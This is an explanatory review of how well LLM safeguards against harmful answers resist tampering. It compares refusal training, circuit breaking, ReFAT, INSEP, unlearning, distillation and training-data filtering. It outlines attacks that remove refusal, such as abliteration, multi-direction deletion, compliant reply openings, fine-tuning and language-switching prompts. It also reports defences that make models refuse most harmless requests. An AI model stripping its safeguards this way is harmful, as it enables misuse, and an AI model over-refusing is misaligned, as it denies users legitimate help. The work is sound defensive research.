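Suppression that researchers add late in training often fails after a little more training. How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model and on where the developer intervened. To prevent harmful answers, a developer can strengthen refusal (a suppression mechanism), disable the parts of the model that produce those answers (an elicitation mechanism), remove the knowledge behind them, or never teach the model that knowledge.

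### Closed and open-weight models

Most users of a closed model can only send it text, because the developer keeps the weights. An attacker has to find a request that the safeguards miss, such as one in Yoruba or one that involves tools, so the safeguards' reach matters most. The developer can also protect the model from outside with input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the option of withdrawing access (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *INSEP*). Durability still matters if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o, a closed model, broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it.

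Anyone can download an open-weight model, edit it and run it unmonitored, so resistance to tampering matters most when choosing its safeguards. A refusal that works in every language gives little protection if an attacker can remove it in an afternoon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering.

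### Making refusal harder to remove

Attackers can permanently remove refusal by deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights, a technique called abliteration. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this works because most refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the signal for refusing in one direction. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 longer refusals that introduce the topic neutrally, decline to help and explain why. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests refused.

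| Model | Original | Original, direction deleted | Long refusals | Long refusals, direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The training lowered scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Deleting the direction afterwards damaged the trained models more than it damaged the original ones. In Llama, it made 11% of responses incoherent and lowered the MMLU score from 46.4% to 41.8%. This fits the idea that refusal had spread to parts of the model that also serve other functions. Some of the "refusals" may have been gibberish, because the judge model only marked responses as safe or unsafe. But even if every incoherent response was counted as a refusal, Llama would still have coherently refused about 82% of the requests.

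Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates the attack during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) sometimes deleted the refusal direction from a model's activations while it processed a harmful request, and trained it to refuse anyway. The model therefore had to learn to recognise harm by other signs. Because the direction shifts as the model learns, they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

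In Llama-3-8B, an attacker who deleted the direction got harmful answers to 53.3% of requests before this training and 10.4% after it. Training on the same refusals without deleting the direction only lowered the rate to 50.8%. The protection therefore came from training the model to refuse with the direction deleted. The training lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.7 points, and the model answered harmless but risky-sounding requests as often as before.

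ReFAT also helped against attacks that change only the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that successful attack prompts push a model's activations away from the refusal direction, so the model treats a harmful request as harmless. When they restored the usual component along that direction, the attacks stopped working. After ReFAT, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 11.5% of the time, down from 29.9%. Some prompts still worked by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from a narrower range of language, so they recommend using more varied examples.

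### Disrupting the production of harmful answers

Refusal training leaves the model able to write a harmful answer if something stops it from refusing. Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to disrupt the model's ability to write that answer. It trains small additions to the weights at several layers to keep activations unchanged on ordinary text and make them perpendicular to their original values on harmful text. For example, an original activation of (3, 4) could become (−4, 3), because their dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. Later layers should then no longer receive the harmful content in a usable form.

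Pruning the weights behind harmful answers worked across different kinds of harm, but brief fine-tuning largely reversed it. Circuit breaking has a better but mixed record. O'Brien and colleagues chose it as a comparison because it had resisted tampering best in an earlier benchmark by Zora Che and colleagues. However, Brugere and colleagues describe a later attack that breaks it by deleting several directions, after deleting only one had failed.

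### How the defences held up on other models

Brugere and colleagues retrained six published defences on eight open models, using each defence's published settings, and added one of their own, INSEP. They then attacked every model in five ways. Four attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth starts the model's reply with a compliant opening. The combined score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − harmfulness) × (lowest behaviour measure) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

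The behaviour measures are the share of responses that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse. A model that never gives a harmful answer but refuses half of harmless requests can therefore score at most 0.5.

| Model | No defence | ReFAT | Circuit breaking | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.376 | 0.436 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
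| OLMo-2-1B | 0.512 | 0.426 | 0.512 | 0.837 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.660 | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.251 | 0.373 | 0.583 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.470 | 0.292 | 0.459 | 0.865 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.527 | 0.379 | 0.539 | 0.814 |
| Phi-4 | 0.618 | 0.293 | 0.669 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.326 | 0.831 |

ReFAT left five of the eight models worse off than they were with no defence. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.801 to 0.734 after the standard deletion of the refusal direction, and raised it from 0.101 to 0.528 when the attacker supplied the start of the reply. Circuit breaking helped a lot in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B but made little difference in the other models. Some of its success in Mistral-7B came from damaging the model, since only 62% of the responses were coherent.

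These results are better evidence that the defences need retuning for each model than that they cannot work. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 versions of circuit breaking on Qwen2.5-7B, the best scored 0.763, compared with 0.459 at the published settings. A developer who copies a defence from one model to another without testing it may get no protection.

INSEP tries to prevent attackers from finding a useful refusal direction by training the model to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along it. It measures their separation as

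separation = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

If harmful requests average 8 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, each with a variance of 2, the separation is 49/4, or about 12. If training moves the averages to 5 and 4, the separation drops to 0.25. An attacker who computes the direction then learns little about what makes the model refuse. The direction computed from Bashkir prompts may have failed to control refusal for a similar reason.

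INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its ordinary answers, so refusal has to rely on some other signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness after the standard deletion was 0.052, and general knowledge did not decline. But the attacks mostly used prompts from the same sources as INSEP's training data, and INSEP was the only defence trained against compliant openings. Brugere and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights of an open model can try.

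Their tests also show that a defence can make a model refuse harmless requests. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced average harmfulness to 0.003, lower than INSEP did, and would have ranked first on that measure alone. But the model then refused 86% of harmless requests from tests designed to catch excessive refusal, and its combined score was 0.087, far below the undefended model's 0.376. Pruning also made Llama refuse most ordinary questions about financial advice.

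This drawback mainly affects people with legitimate reasons to ask about risky subjects. The developer of a closed model can reduce it by combining a milder refusal policy with monitoring. The developer of an open model can't monitor its use after release and may be tempted to make refusal stricter, even though attackers can try to remove it and ordinary users would face more refusals.

### Removing what the model has learned

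A model that lacks the knowledge behind a harmful answer does not need to suppress that answer. Most unlearning methods only hide the knowledge, but two newer approaches try to remove more of it.

Representation erasure tries to remove information from a model's activations. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used it to make models less likely to write toxic text. They trained a small classifier to tell from the activation at each token whether a passage was toxic, while training the language model to prevent this. A second part of the loss kept the model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original ones. The classifier used activations from the last layer before the output, so if toxic and harmless continuations produced the same activations there, the model would also predict the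 same next tokens after both.

To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity on prompts from a different dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any intervention, average toxicity was 0.513 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.486 for Gemma-2B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour harmless continuations over toxic ones without targeting its activations.

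| Method | GPT-2, before retraining | GPT-2, after | Gemma, before retraining | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation erasure | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

Erasure did best, but its advantage over DPO was moderate. In GPT-2, retraining reversed 29% of the reduction in toxicity from erasure and 46% of the reduction from DPO. In Gemma, the figures were 15% and 25%. (These shares are calculated from the table.) Circuit breaking was far less consistent. In GPT-2, retraining on ten examples left the model more toxic than it had been originally. In Gemma, where circuit breaking had reduced toxicity less, retraining on ten examples had almost no effect.

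Erasure did not lower Gemma's MMLU score, but an attack with ten examples is mild, and both models are small. A classifier's failure to detect information also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 0.240 after training against a simple linear classifier and 0.191 after training against a slightly more complex one, so the second classifier evidently detected something that the first missed. Probe-based audits have the same problem, since a probe may fail only because it is too simple.

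The other approach moves the wanted behaviour into a new set of weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether changing a model's outputs could be enough to remove a skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never had a skill and still have much of that skill in its weights.

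A model that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model, or student, can learn only from what appears in the old model's outputs, so Lee and colleagues recommend unlearning first and distilling afterwards. Students made this way relearned Korean much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. The same was true of multiplication and division in a second experiment.

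Distillation makes unlearning more durable, but the student also copies whatever the initial unlearning failed to suppress. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another method, and the student trained from it resisted relearning less well. If a model has forgotten a fact only in English, a student trained on its answers in several languages could still learn the fact.

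Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and using distillation to repair it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and receives a little noise. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. Producing it took 60% to 80% as much computing power as that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

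The results were weaker in Gemma-2-2B, an existing model trained on ordinary text. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

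Developers without the resources for this can instead use the unlearning method that avoids the largest components of a model's activations. The best version by Xiao and colleagues kept accuracy on the dates of historical events to 30.9% after retraining, compared with 64.3% for RMU, and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.3 points. For a closed model that outsiders cannot retrain, resistance to retraining matters less than whether the unlearning works in every language and wording.

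### Leaving material out of the training data

The most durable results come from models that were never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter out this text, they first flagged documents that contained enough specialist terms to need a closer look, about 8% of the main training set. They then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

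The classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. By comparison, a single example could unlock many of the password-locked models. Because the filtered models lack the knowledge, an attacker has no elicitation mechanism to recover and must use fine-tuning to teach them the subject from the beginning.

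Filtering takes little extra compute only if the developer decides on it before training. Adding an overlooked topic to the filter later means training the model again. The models tested were also only modestly capable. The unfiltered one answered about half of the hazardous biology questions correctly, where guessing would give a quarter. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

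A filtered model can also use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, such as in a document it found with a search tool. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it acts on how the model processes harmful text, wherever the text came from. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The developer of a closed model can prevent the fine-tuning and screen the search results, but the developer of an open model can do neither once the model is public.

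Filtering seems to work less well for skills that overlap with ordinary work. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to preserve general programming ability. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

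The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very good at hacking. This is probably partly because finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. The details of a dangerous virus are harder to work out from general knowledge. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on an earlier model, Kimi K3, which could already solve 33.3% of the tasks. The scores don't show how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore the lost ability.

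Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, which is a narrower goal than making the model safe. Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cuts, Moonshot's model would have exceeded that score, but the released version stayed below it.
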